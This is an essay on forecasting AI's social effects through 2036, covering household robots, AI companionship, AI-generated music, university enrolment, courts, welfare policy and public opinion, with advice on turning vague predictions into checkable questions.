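| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Works in the laboratory |
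| Tidying a bedroom | Puts clothes away and makes beds in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first try | Works in the laboratory |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Different robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none does the whole job | Serious limits |
| Taking out the rubbish | No robot has removed the bag from an indoor bin or closed it | Serious limits |
| Cooking simple meals | Robots have made a sandwich and an omelette, but none can learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations | Early research |

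The robots are two to ten times slower than people, which matters little if the owner is out. A bigger problem is that homes vary and keep changing. A warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, but a family buys new pans and leaves toys on the stairs. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, but a family's washing is more varied than towels, which are nearly identical.

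In January 2026, robot vacuum cleaners were the only robots common in homes, but 1X expected to deliver its first NEO humanoids to American households that year (The Robot Report, 2026). NEO costs $20,000, or about $500 a month. Bank of America projects that annual shipments of humanoids will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Even the 2026 figure is ambitious, since Robots in Life's *Market Intelligence* cites a count of just over 13,000 for 2025. Many humanoids will go to factories, but even if every one shipped in 2030 went to an American home, fewer than one household in a hundred would get one that year.

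Scott Alexander's definition of AGI covers knowledge work, so AGI could arrive without any robot that can cook. It would help engineers design better robots, but factories would still have to make millions of motors, hands and batteries, and families would have to be able to afford the robots. A laundry robot wouldn't be good evidence of AGI either, since even Ege Erdil, who predicts later dates for AGI, expects a laundry robot by next year.

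Errands that consist of ordering, booking and filling in forms can be automated without a robot. In a forecast published in 2023, 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan rated grocery shopping the easiest household task to automate and childcare the hardest. They predicted that on average 39% of the time spent on domestic tasks could be automated within ten years, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*. The World Economic Forum's *Robots Could Be Doing 40% of Your Chores by 2035* restated the forecast more strongly, saying that machines *will* do 44% of housework and 28% of care work.

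A time-use survey, in which people record how they spent a day, can test the stronger version. Americans spend roughly two hours a day on housework, so a 44% cut would save about 53 minutes. The survey would detect the change whether it came from a robot or a meal delivery, even if people didn't know AI was involved. Much of the AI in homes may be invisible. In *Work Quake*, a collection of expert essays by Hutson, Downes and colleagues, Stephen Downes expects most AI to be built into other products, as it is in a car's cruise control. Asking people whether they use AI would then miss much of it.

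Another measure is how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the average among American chatbot users at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The 2030 figure equals $18,000 a year, about what people in a 2019 experiment wanted for giving up search engines for a year ($17,530). The comparison is rough because the methods differed, and a few heavy users pull the average up. Still, these experts apparently expect even very capable AI to be worth about as much to its users in 2030 as search engines were in 2019.

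### Companionship and family life

Estimates of how many people have AI companions depend heavily on the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, found that one in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% of all adults said they used chatbots for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of adults who use the internet, because it counted anyone who used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. A forecaster who took the 4% as a baseline and the 27% as the outcome would record nearly sevenfold growth even if nobody had changed their habits.

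*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts what share of adults would use AI daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The median forecast was 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% when they answered. The 6% counts only daily users but is still higher than Pew's 4%, because the question includes emotional support and ordinary socialising. Anyone checking this forecast in 2030 will need to repeat the original question.

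The panel did not assume AGI, and present chatbots can already hold a sympathetic conversation at any hour. Reaching 15% in 2030 would therefore be almost no evidence of whether AGI had arrived. AGI might add a companion that also ran the household, remembered a decade of family history and arranged a parent's care. By 2036 that could make daily use much more common, especially among people who live alone. People who expect slow change also expect growth, but they think AI will fill spare minutes while family life continues much as before.

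Public distaste could limit the use of AI companions even if the technology is excellent. In June, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Disapproval may also make people reluctant to admit to having an AI friend, so surveys could understate how many people have one. Counting the hours people spend with family and friends avoids this problem, but those hours could rise along with chatbot use if AI takes people's jobs and leaves them more time for both.

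Raising children would probably change least. The experts from Britain and Japan thought childcare was the hardest domestic task to automate, and parents may not want to hand it over anyway. Downes expects AI and robots to eliminate most office and manual work, but still thinks people will need other people for "hand-holding" during stressful events. Even a child with the kind of virtual friends Hobbhahn describes would need an adult to collect them from school.

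Company figures are a poor substitute for surveys. MaxR (2021), in *What will be the largest customer base*, asked forecasters on Metaculus how many customers the biggest romantic AI companion would have before 2025. The community estimated 5.84 million, but the question resolved as "ambiguous", so the forecast's accuracy is unknown.

### Music and other entertainment

AI has changed the supply of music much faster than it has changed what people listen to. Since January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. The figures below come from The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

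| Fully AI-made music on Deezer | Early 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks uploaded per day | 10,000 | 75,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | – | 44% | More than 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | – | 1–3% | 1–3% |

Even the 1–3% overstates how much people listen to AI music. In 2025, up to 85% of these streams were fake plays generated to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening would be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Most subscribers had barely heard any AI music, so the upload figures alone are a poor measure of how much of it people hear.

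Poor quality is unlikely to explain AI music's small share of streams on Deezer. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so listeners seldom come across them. According to The Star, AI-generated bands have attracted millions of streams on Spotify, where listeners were not told how the music was made. Deezer's figure therefore reflects its own rules as well as its customers' taste. A change in those rules could raise the share of streams without any progress in AI, so a forecast should cover that case.

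The measure also excludes songs that people make with some help from AI. Hobbhahn expected musicians to draft their work with AI and make only the final changes themselves. If he is right, AI could contribute to most hits while fully AI-made tracks stayed at 3% of streams.

AGI would add little to the supply of songs, since existing AI already makes more than anyone could listen to. It could matter more for works that need a consistent plot over many hours. If AGI arrives early, people in 2036 might watch series written around their own interests, with AI-generated actors. People who expect slower change think studios will use AI to cut costs while audiences keep following famous actors and singers.

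Some entertainment depends on who is performing. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still watch humans play. Partly for this reason, Hobbhahn left sport almost unchanged in his scenario, and live concerts should change little too. In Deezer's survey, 52% of respondents thought fully AI-made songs should stay out of the main charts. A chart company could exclude such songs however good they became.

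### Numbers for 2031 and 2036

The predictions below are rough judgements, meant to make both views testable. All except those about Deezer refer to the United States, and the columns for early AGI assume that AGI arrives by the end of 2031.

| Measure | 2025–26 | 2031, early AGI | 2036, early AGI | 2036, slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who went to a professional for health information in the past year | About 80% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
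| Housework per person per day | About 2 hours | 1 hour 55 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 18% | 30% | 20% |
| Fully AI-made share of Deezer streams | 1–3% | 4% | 12% | 5% |

The companionship figures for 2036 lie on either side of 24%, the value on a straight line between the expert panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040. The saving in housework is smaller than the World Economic Forum's figure implies, because many families will not own a capable robot by 2036 even if one is on sale. The music row is the weakest test of AGI, because a change in Deezer's recommendations could easily close the gap between the two views.

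Visits to health professionals are a better test of whether AGI has arrived, but mainly if they fall. A fall to 55% would be hard to explain without AI that could do most of a doctor's desk work and a law that allowed it to. If the figure stayed at 75%, AGI might still have arrived, because legislators or cautious patients could have kept doctors in charge.

Life satisfaction may not change under either view. The world's average score in 2025 was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it has barely moved in more than a decade. Most groups of forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to reach only about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. They noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly affected the score. Some also thought that gains in wealth would go to too few people or that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

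## Predicting schools, courts, government and politics

An accountancy firm can change its software at any time, and if it waits too long it may lose clients to a cheaper rival. Most state schools don't face that competition. Their terms start on fixed dates, a public body sets their budget once a year, and children must attend whether or not a chatbot teaches better. Judges must hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can review. In law and medicine, only licensed people may practise, and members of the profession usually help write the rules.

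Election schedules can also delay the government's response to AGI. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2031. Americans next choose a president in November 2032, and the winner takes office in January 2033. Congress might pass a welfare law later that year, and an agency might need until 2035 to write the regulations and start paying people. A forecast of new payments in 2033 would then be wrong, even if voters had wanted them as soon as AGI arrived. If AGI arrived in 2027, the same steps would lead to payments in about 2031.

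Governments can also move faster than markets, because a law applies to everyone at once. In March 2020 they closed most of the world's schools within a few weeks. Companies tend to adopt a technology gradually, but rules change in steps, so it makes more sense to estimate the chance that a particular rule will change by a given date than to extend a trend.

### Schools and universities

In *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, a scenario the blogger L Rudolf L published in 2025, the American higher-education bubble seems to be bursting by 2026 because of both fears about automation and politics. By 2030 companies in rich countries have stopped hiring new office workers, and charisma and conformity count for more than intellect.

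Total enrolment shows no sign of this yet. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), it was 0.2% higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%. People who expect slow change would predict that universities will keep their students but change what they teach. They should still allow for a decline by 2036, because American births fell after 2007 and there will be fewer 18-year-olds. As a rough forecast, enrolment in autumn 2036 will be 92% of the 2026 total if change is slow, and 75% if AGI arrives by the end of 2031.

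Schools will probably change less, since they also look after children while parents work. American public schools have about 15 pupils per teacher, and that ratio could easily stay between 13 and 17 until 2036 with or without AGI. By then, software might do most of the explaining and marking while schools still employ the same number of adults.

### Why computing is losing students

Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Four-year institutions had already lost 8.1% of their computing students in 2025, which left about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Together, the two declines cut computing enrolment at four-year institutions by just under a fifth, to roughly 530,000. The 2026 figures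 are preliminary, and the Clearinghouse will publish final ones in January.

Matthew Holsapple, a research director at the National Student Clearinghouse, gave Michigan Public (2026) two reasons for the 2025 decline in computing enrollment: AI and a drop in international students. The drop in international students cannot explain the decline among undergraduates. The Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that the number of international undergraduates rose 3.9% in spring 2026, while computing enrollment at four-year institutions fell 8.4%. It is a better explanation for graduate students, whose international numbers fell 4.3%. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions new limits on federal loans, but these apply to graduate study, and in 2026 computing lost undergraduates faster than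 graduate students.

Some students may be learning much the same things in data science, but that shift would explain only part of computing's decline. Computing lost 54,000 undergraduates in 2025 alone. *Fewer US College Students Major in CS, More Choose Data Science, Engineering* reports more than 35,000 data science and analytics majors in 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020. Even if all of them would otherwise have chosen computing, those five years of growth would offset only about two-thirds of computing's loss in 2025.

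An ordinary boom and bust is harder to rule out as an explanation for falling computing enrolment. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computing undergraduates grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computing majors in its final year and 34 in the year below. Computing enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash, when AI could not have been the cause.

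The timing partly supports this explanation. Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer computing degrees in 2026 than in 2025, or almost 14% fewer. Most students graduating in 2026 would have chosen their subject by about 2024, when AI could handle only short programming tasks. But ChatGPT was already popular and technology companies had been laying people off, so students had two reasons to choose another subject.

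Engineering grew 7.3% in 2025, and health courses at four-year institutions grew 6.2% in 2026. Students may have chosen these subjects to avoid work that AI does well or because employers were hiring, and we can't tell which from the growth alone.

AI probably explains part of the decline in enrolment, mostly by changing what 18-year-olds expect of their job prospects. Guy Berger's figures show that employment of software developers has not collapsed, although beginners have found it harder to enter the occupation. If this is an ordinary bust, enrolment should recover within a few years of technology companies hiring beginners again. If AI is the main cause, enrolment should keep falling even after that hiring resumes, and it should also fall in other subjects exposed to AI, such as accounting.

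On short timelines, a reasonable prediction is that four-year institutions will have 300,000 computing students in autumn 2031, which would require enrollment to fall by nearly 11% a year. If change is slow, a reasonable prediction is 480,000. Enrollment near the lower figure would be good evidence that young people believed in short timelines, but weaker evidence that they were right.

### Courts and the professions

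In Rudolf's scenario, AI can technically do most legal work by the end of 2025, but laws in many countries protect lawyers from being replaced by it. Firms still hire fewer junior lawyers, because not hiring people is easier than firing them. On the slow-change view, lawyers use AI to write more documents, but cases take as long as before.

Both views therefore allow for human lawyers and judges in 2036. Legislatures set the number of judges, so a better measure is the number of American states that let software represent a client in court with no lawyer responsible for it. No state allows this in 2026. If AGI arrives by the end of 2031, the chance that at least one state will allow it by the end of 2036 is perhaps 30%, most likely for small claims. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the chance seems to be about 5%.

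Courts may also have to decide whether companies are allowed to build AGI. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

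A suit of this size can easily take two or three years to reach a verdict, and longer with appeals. If AI as good as top experts arrives before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, the verdict could come afterwards. A judge could issue a temporary order much sooner, but would have to accept a new use of consumer law against some of the world's richest companies. As of early December 2026, no American court had ordered a company to stop training a model. The chance that one does so by the end of 2028, in this case or another, seems to be 3% at most.

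### Public administration and welfare

Rudolf expects governments to protect jobs by requiring human involvement in work. In the scenario, the European Union passes such a law in 2028, covering many corporate and government tasks. In the United States, critics of a similar bill object that people would merely approve what the software had already decided. Its defenders reply that this is intended, because the bill would amount to a basic income in the form of pointless jobs. By 2036, almost everyone in the EU lives on some kind of regular state payment, received through a patronage system too complicated for people to understand unaided.

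To tell whether officials still make decisions, it is more useful to measure how often they change what the software proposed than to count civil servants. Caseworkers who reject one recommendation in ten are still making some of the decisions, but at one in ten thousand their signatures are a formality. On the slow-change view, software drafts letters and flags suspected fraud while caseworkers continue to decide claims. Since 2018, European data-protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects, so part of Rudolf's 2028 law already exists.

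Welfare programs are easier to measure because governments have to pass laws and spend money to create them. In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Jacobs and Imas, two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies that governments could adopt. They consider how each policy would affect people's well-being and their say in society, whether it would work across different economic futures, and whether a government could carry it out.

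A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses a group of AI agents to evaluate 24 measures under disruption ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical economy that needs no human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy of introducing measures in phases, starting with a negative income tax and adding targeted industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. The ranking deserves some caution because an AI company has an interest in which remedies governments choose, and AI agents are untested judges of welfare policy. It is still useful as a list of laws that might pass.

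A negative income tax pays people who earn little and withdraws the money gradually as they earn more:

payment = guaranteed amount − withdrawal rate × earnings

A negative income tax might, for example, guarantee $12,000 and reduce that payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings would receive $12,000, someone who earned $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. The United States already has a tax credit for low earners, but it pays nothing to people with no earnings, so Congress could double it without creating a negative income tax. The predictions below are meant to exclude changes like this, which come close to the predicted policy but don't meet its definition. The probabilities are rough judgements.

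| Prediction for the United States | Position in 2026 | If AGI arrives by the end of 2031 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2036, a federal law pays cash to working-age adults without earnings, children or a disability, doesn't require them to have worked or to seek work, and reduces the payment gradually as they earn | No such law | 20% | 3% |
| By 31 December 2034, Congress has provided at least $20 billion to create jobs in regions or industries that the law's own text describes as harmed by AI | No such law | 35% | 8% |

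Basic income has a precedent. In 1970 the House of Representatives passed a version of a negative income tax that President Nixon had proposed, but it died in the Senate. So the idea can come close to becoming law without AI, though a popular president's support was not enough to pass it. Cost would be an obstacle even in a booming economy. In Rudolf's scenario, a full basic income still looks expensive even though American GDP grows by 5% a year in 2031 and 2032.

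Industrial subsidies pass more easily, but often for other reasons, above all competition with China. The second prediction therefore depends on the text of the law, which anyone can read, because people could argue for years about legislators' motives.

### Public opinion and elections

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI. In late September, 64% of adults thought it was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

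Politicians have not yet found a way to benefit from this. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of the issue. Voters who dislike a policy but see no party offering a better one may not vote, or may vote based on other issues.

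Polls on whether AI is advancing too quickly are hard to compare because some record more people as unsure than others. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. But Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among people in Pew's survey who gave a view, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. A forecaster who switched from one pollster to the other could find an 11-point change or almost none, depending on whether they excluded the unsure.

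The gap between the parties varies even more from poll to poll. AP-NORC found 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast", a gap of 22 points. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66%, a gap of five points. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two pollsters may reach different kinds of Republicans. Anyone predicting that AI will divide the parties therefore has to specify one pollster and one question.

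Concern has grown much more slowly than AI's abilities. In Pew Research Center's regular surveys (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Young adults, whose first jobs are at stake, have moved further. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

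Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI is a good measure of public mood because its wording has stayed the same for years. On the slow-change view, perhaps 54% will be more concerned than excited in June 2033. If AGI arrives by the end of 2031, 63% seems more likely, though cheap medical advice and higher incomes for some could lower the figure. The question doesn't measure political pressure, since most people can be concerned about AI without changing their vote.

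### Governments in three scenarios

Published scenarios differ less about whether governments will react than about how much time they will have.

| Scenario | How the government reacts | When |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Officials work closely with the leading AI company, mostly in secret. After a leak, a small oversight committee must choose between slowing down and racing China | October 2027 |
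| *A History of the Future* | Western governments require human involvement in office work. The United States later licenses local businesses to rent out robots | 2028 to 2033 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and inspect each other's compliance | By 2030 |

In *AI 2027*, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and within a year a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. But the public learns about the most advanced systems late, and fewer than a dozen people make the decisive choice. Schools and courts have no time to adapt before the scenario ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario partly on wargames, which are a sensible way to study how a few officials might behave in a crisis but are much less useful for studying millions of voters or thousands of school boards.

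In Rudolf's scenario, AI is not a central issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and in 2028 it still isn't hurting many voters, although journalists and programmers are frightened. Mass layoffs are rare because companies are already profitable, managers like having large departments, and layoffs attract online mobs. The turning point is the 2032 election, when about a hundred thousand people lose their jobs to robots in the months before the vote. The Republicans win narrowly, and in 2033 they pass an act to lend "ordinary Americans" money to buy robots and rent them to their neighbours. Someone who owns ten plumbing robots does almost no work but counts as a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

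The details are surely wrong, but the political reasoning is plausible. Voters and politicians often prefer something that looks like a job to an open handout, which is one reason to keep the probability of a negative income tax low. Rudolf's 2032 crisis also involves only a hundred thousand people, fewer than one American worker in a thousand, so forecasters who wait for unemployment to jump before they expect new laws may wait too long.

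The AI Futures Project calls the third scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a July interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how the two countries could agree to slow AI development and what would most likely happen if they don't.

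Plan A would not be a failed forecast if no treaty appeared, but it does make a forecast about 2030, which people can test if governments do nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says the loudest objection came from people who don't expect superintelligence any time soon and see no reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, allows for that possibility by setting out five futures, including a plateau in AI progress, so that policymakers can look for measures that work in all of them.

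By the end of 2029, an ordinary newspaper reader should be able to tell these stories apart. In the first, Washington would have faced an emergency by then. In the second, people would be having a routine argument about which office tasks need a human signature. In the third, the United States and China would at least have held serious talks. If the main AI news in 2029 is still the electricity bills of people who live near data centres, that would be evidence against the first story and slight evidence against the second, and would suggest that nobody had taken up the third.

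### Forecasts that change what they predict

The AI Futures Project published a frightening forecast and then a plan to prevent what it described. If the plan succeeds, the forecast will look wrong. Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of laws, elections or jobs can affect what they predict, because voters and officials can act on them.

Let *p* be the chance of some outcome if nobody reacts, *q* the chance if people react effectively, and *r* the chance that they do:

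chance of the outcome = (1 − r) × p + r × q

Suppose that mass unemployment has a 50% chance if the public doesn't react and a 10% chance if it does, and that the chance of a reaction is 0.6 times the published probability. If a famous forecaster publishes 50%, the chance of a reaction is 30% and the true chance of mass unemployment falls to 38%. If she publishes 38%, a reaction is less likely and the true chance rises to about 41%. Only a forecast of about 40% stays correct after people read it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly the public responds to forecasts, but the example shows that a forecaster can allow for the reaction instead of giving up on forecasting.

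A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Investors who believe in AGI by 2030 pay for more data centres, and a president who believes that China is close to AGI may refuse to slow down. If students avoid computing because they have heard that AI will replace programmers, employers may face a shortage in 2030. The warning would look right if employers responded by buying more AI, but wrong if they paid young programmers more instead.

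Few forecasters are famous enough for their own predictions to influence events, but they still have to account for how people react to events and to warnings from better-known figures such as Dario Amodei. The simplest way is to publish a separate probability for the reaction, as in the two predictions about welfare and industrial policy. A forecaster who says that protest will stop mass layoffs has then made a claim that can be proved wrong. Leaving motives out of the prediction helps, because anyone can check whether Congress passed a law, but not whether it did so because of a forecast.

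It is also possible to predict that either the harm or the response will happen:

> By 31 December 2032, at least one of the following will be true: (a) the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job has averaged 76% or less over a calendar year, or (b) a federal law is in force that forbids employers to replace staff with AI in three or more occupations, or forbids companies to train AI systems above a stated size.

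About 80% of that age group had a job in 2026. Someone with short timelines might give this prediction a 50% chance, and someone who expects slow change perhaps 12%, mainly because an ordinary deep recession could satisfy the first part. If neither part comes true, the person with short timelines can't reply that the government stepped in just in time. The second part has to be something governments would rarely do otherwise. A law that only required companies to label AI-generated pictures would make the prediction too easy, because it could pass in almost any future.

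Laws affect some outcomes less than others. A licensing rule can stop software from practising as a lawyer, but not from passing a private test of legal work, so a forecaster can predict the test result and the rule separately. A well-known forecaster who worries about influencing events can also keep a prediction secret until its deadline, by depositing it with a notary or publishing a short code computed from the text. If she published a code, anyone can later check that the revealed text produces it. Secrecy protects the forecast's accuracy, but it also prevents people from using a warning to prepare.

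## Turning a vague prediction into a question that can be settled

A sealed prediction is useful only if the people who open it agree on whether it came true. Kokotajlo and colleagues found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", so they included many numbers in *AI 2027*, but readers have still disputed what some of its sentences meant. A good test is whether two strangers who don't know what the forecaster intended would read the prediction after its deadline and reach the same verdict.

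### Six decisions

Suppose someone predicts that before long everyone will be afraid of losing their job to AI. Turning this into a question takes six decisions.

1. Choose one outcome. Fear could mean what workers tell a pollster, or whether they retrain or save more. The pollster's figure is the easiest to get.
2. Find a figure that somebody already publishes. Gallup asks American workers whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete. "Technology" is broader than AI, so a panic about warehouse robots would count too.
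3. Set a threshold against the baseline. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers have this worry, seven points more than a year earlier. Two more years of that would give 41%, so a threshold of 40% in 2028 means, roughly, that the present rise continues.
4. Fix the date of the measurement and the date of the verdict, because official figures can appear a year after the period they cover.
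5. Write down now what happens if the figures are late, revised or missing.
6. Name the person or body who will decide, preferably someone who doesn't care about the answer.

A threshold also has to be far enough from the baseline that chance alone is unlikely to reach it. For two polls of *n* people each, in which a share *p* gives the same answer, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about:

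1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 workers in each poll and *p* at 27%, that is 3.9 percentage points. A threshold of 30% would therefore be useless, since worry could stay the same and the poll still reach it. The finished question might read:

> In a Gallup poll taken in 2028, at least 40% of employed American adults will say they worry that technology could make their job obsolete. The result is the figure shown on Gallup's website on 31 December 2028. If Gallup doesn't ask the question in 2028, another national poll with the same wording counts instead. If there is none, the prediction is void.

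Some outcomes have no published figures. For these, *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, proposes a "resolution council", a group that would give its best estimate when a question is due to be settled. One of its questions is what share of all working hours people will spend overseeing AI models. A council could settle such questions, but forecasters would then have to predict its judgement as well as the outcome.

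Forecasters and their readers can easily miss that difference. Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel what share of its members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes a reader's objection that the report on the panel had presented the figure as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and a later note that the institute had corrected the wording.

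### Three predictions rewritten

Around the start of 2025, a blogger wrote some predictions, mainly for family and friends, about what AI might change over the next two to ten years, and planned to review them a year later. The predictions are sensible, but like most predictions of this kind, they are hard to check.

The blogger thought that in about two years the headcount of mature corporations would stall and even begin to fall. Strangers could disagree about which corporations are mature, whether one flat year is a stall, and whether it matters if half the firms are still growing. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, state how many people they employ in their annual reports, which suggests this version:

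> This prediction covers the 100 companies in the S&P 500 that had the most employees at the end of 2024, excluding any founded after 2004. Their annual reports for 2027 will show no more employees in total than their reports for 2026. Both totals exclude any company that has merged, split up or left the stock market by then.

One person could do this sum in a weekend. Repeating it for each of the past ten years would show how unusual a flat year is. If the total failed to grow in three of them, another flat year would be unremarkable. The rewritten question leaves out small firms, most foreign firms and agency staff. It also leaves out why headcount might stop growing. The blogger expected AI to make each worker more productive, but pointed out that many workers are about to retire with too few young people to replace them, which alone could stop headcount growing.

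The education prediction was that within five years, families in large cities in developed countries would be able to choose experimental schools where personalised AI leads most of the instruction. Alpha School, an American private chain, already advertises about two hours a day of academic lessons taught by software. That is most of the academic teaching but much less than half of the school day, so the prediction could already be true or still be far off, depending on which of the two "instruction" means.

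> On 31 December 2029, in at least three of New York, London, Paris, Tokyo and Toronto, parents can enrol a ten-year-old in a legally recognised full-time school where software teaches more than half of the lesson hours in mathematics, science and the main language. Software teaches a lesson if pupils work through its material and no adult presents any. The prediction is settled using the schools' published timetables.

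This version leaves out whether the software adapts to each child, which was the appeal of the idea, because a timetable can't show that. It also still predicts only that such schools will be available, so three schools with forty pupils each would satisfy it. Checking whether they had become common would mean paying for a survey, because no government statistics count children taught by AI.

Finally, the blogger expected that within five to ten years some regions of the United States, China and Europe would allow people to own fully autonomous cars that earn money while their owners are at work. The deadline has to be ten years, because the prediction can't be proved wrong before then. The word "allow" is ambiguous too, since a place with no law on the subject arguably allows it today.

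> By 31 December 2034, in at least one American state, one Chinese city and one European country, private individuals will own at least 100 cars that have each carried paying passengers on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Figures from a regulator or a ride company settle the question. If neither publishes figures for a place, the prediction counts as false for that place.

The judge should record the results for America, China and Europe separately, because a forecaster who was right about America and China but wrong about Europe got most of the prediction right. The question no longer covers profit. A car can collect fares every day and still lose money after the owner pays for cleaning, insurance and wear, and no public source would show that.

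All three versions are narrower and duller than the originals. A forecaster who wants to cover more of the original idea can write two or three questions about it, each missing a different part.

### *AI 2027* and public attention

*AI 2027* predicted that a fifth of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem by autumn 2027. This prediction has a number and a date, and Gallup publishes a suitable figure nearly every month, so it can be checked. By August 2026 the forecasters were calling public attention their biggest predictive error. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before but the share in the survey had not risen.

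Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows why the figure is so low. People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. "Advancement of computers/technology", the category for AI, got 1%. Someone can be worried about AI and still think of grocery prices first, and someone who fears AI will take their job may answer "jobs".

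Other surveys from 2026 do find concern, though how much depends on the question:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 6% of registered voters listed AI among their two top issues. In the same poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year.
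- Saad's figure for workers who worry about their jobs went up by a third in one year.

The objection to the measure is reasonable. But the scenario predicted that AI would become a *priority* for a fifth of the country, and Gallup measures priorities well. Jain's question let people choose two issues, and its 6% was also far below 20%. The original prediction should stay on the record as written, and any different measure should be used in the next prediction. If forecasters could replace a measure after seeing the result, they could always avoid being wrong.

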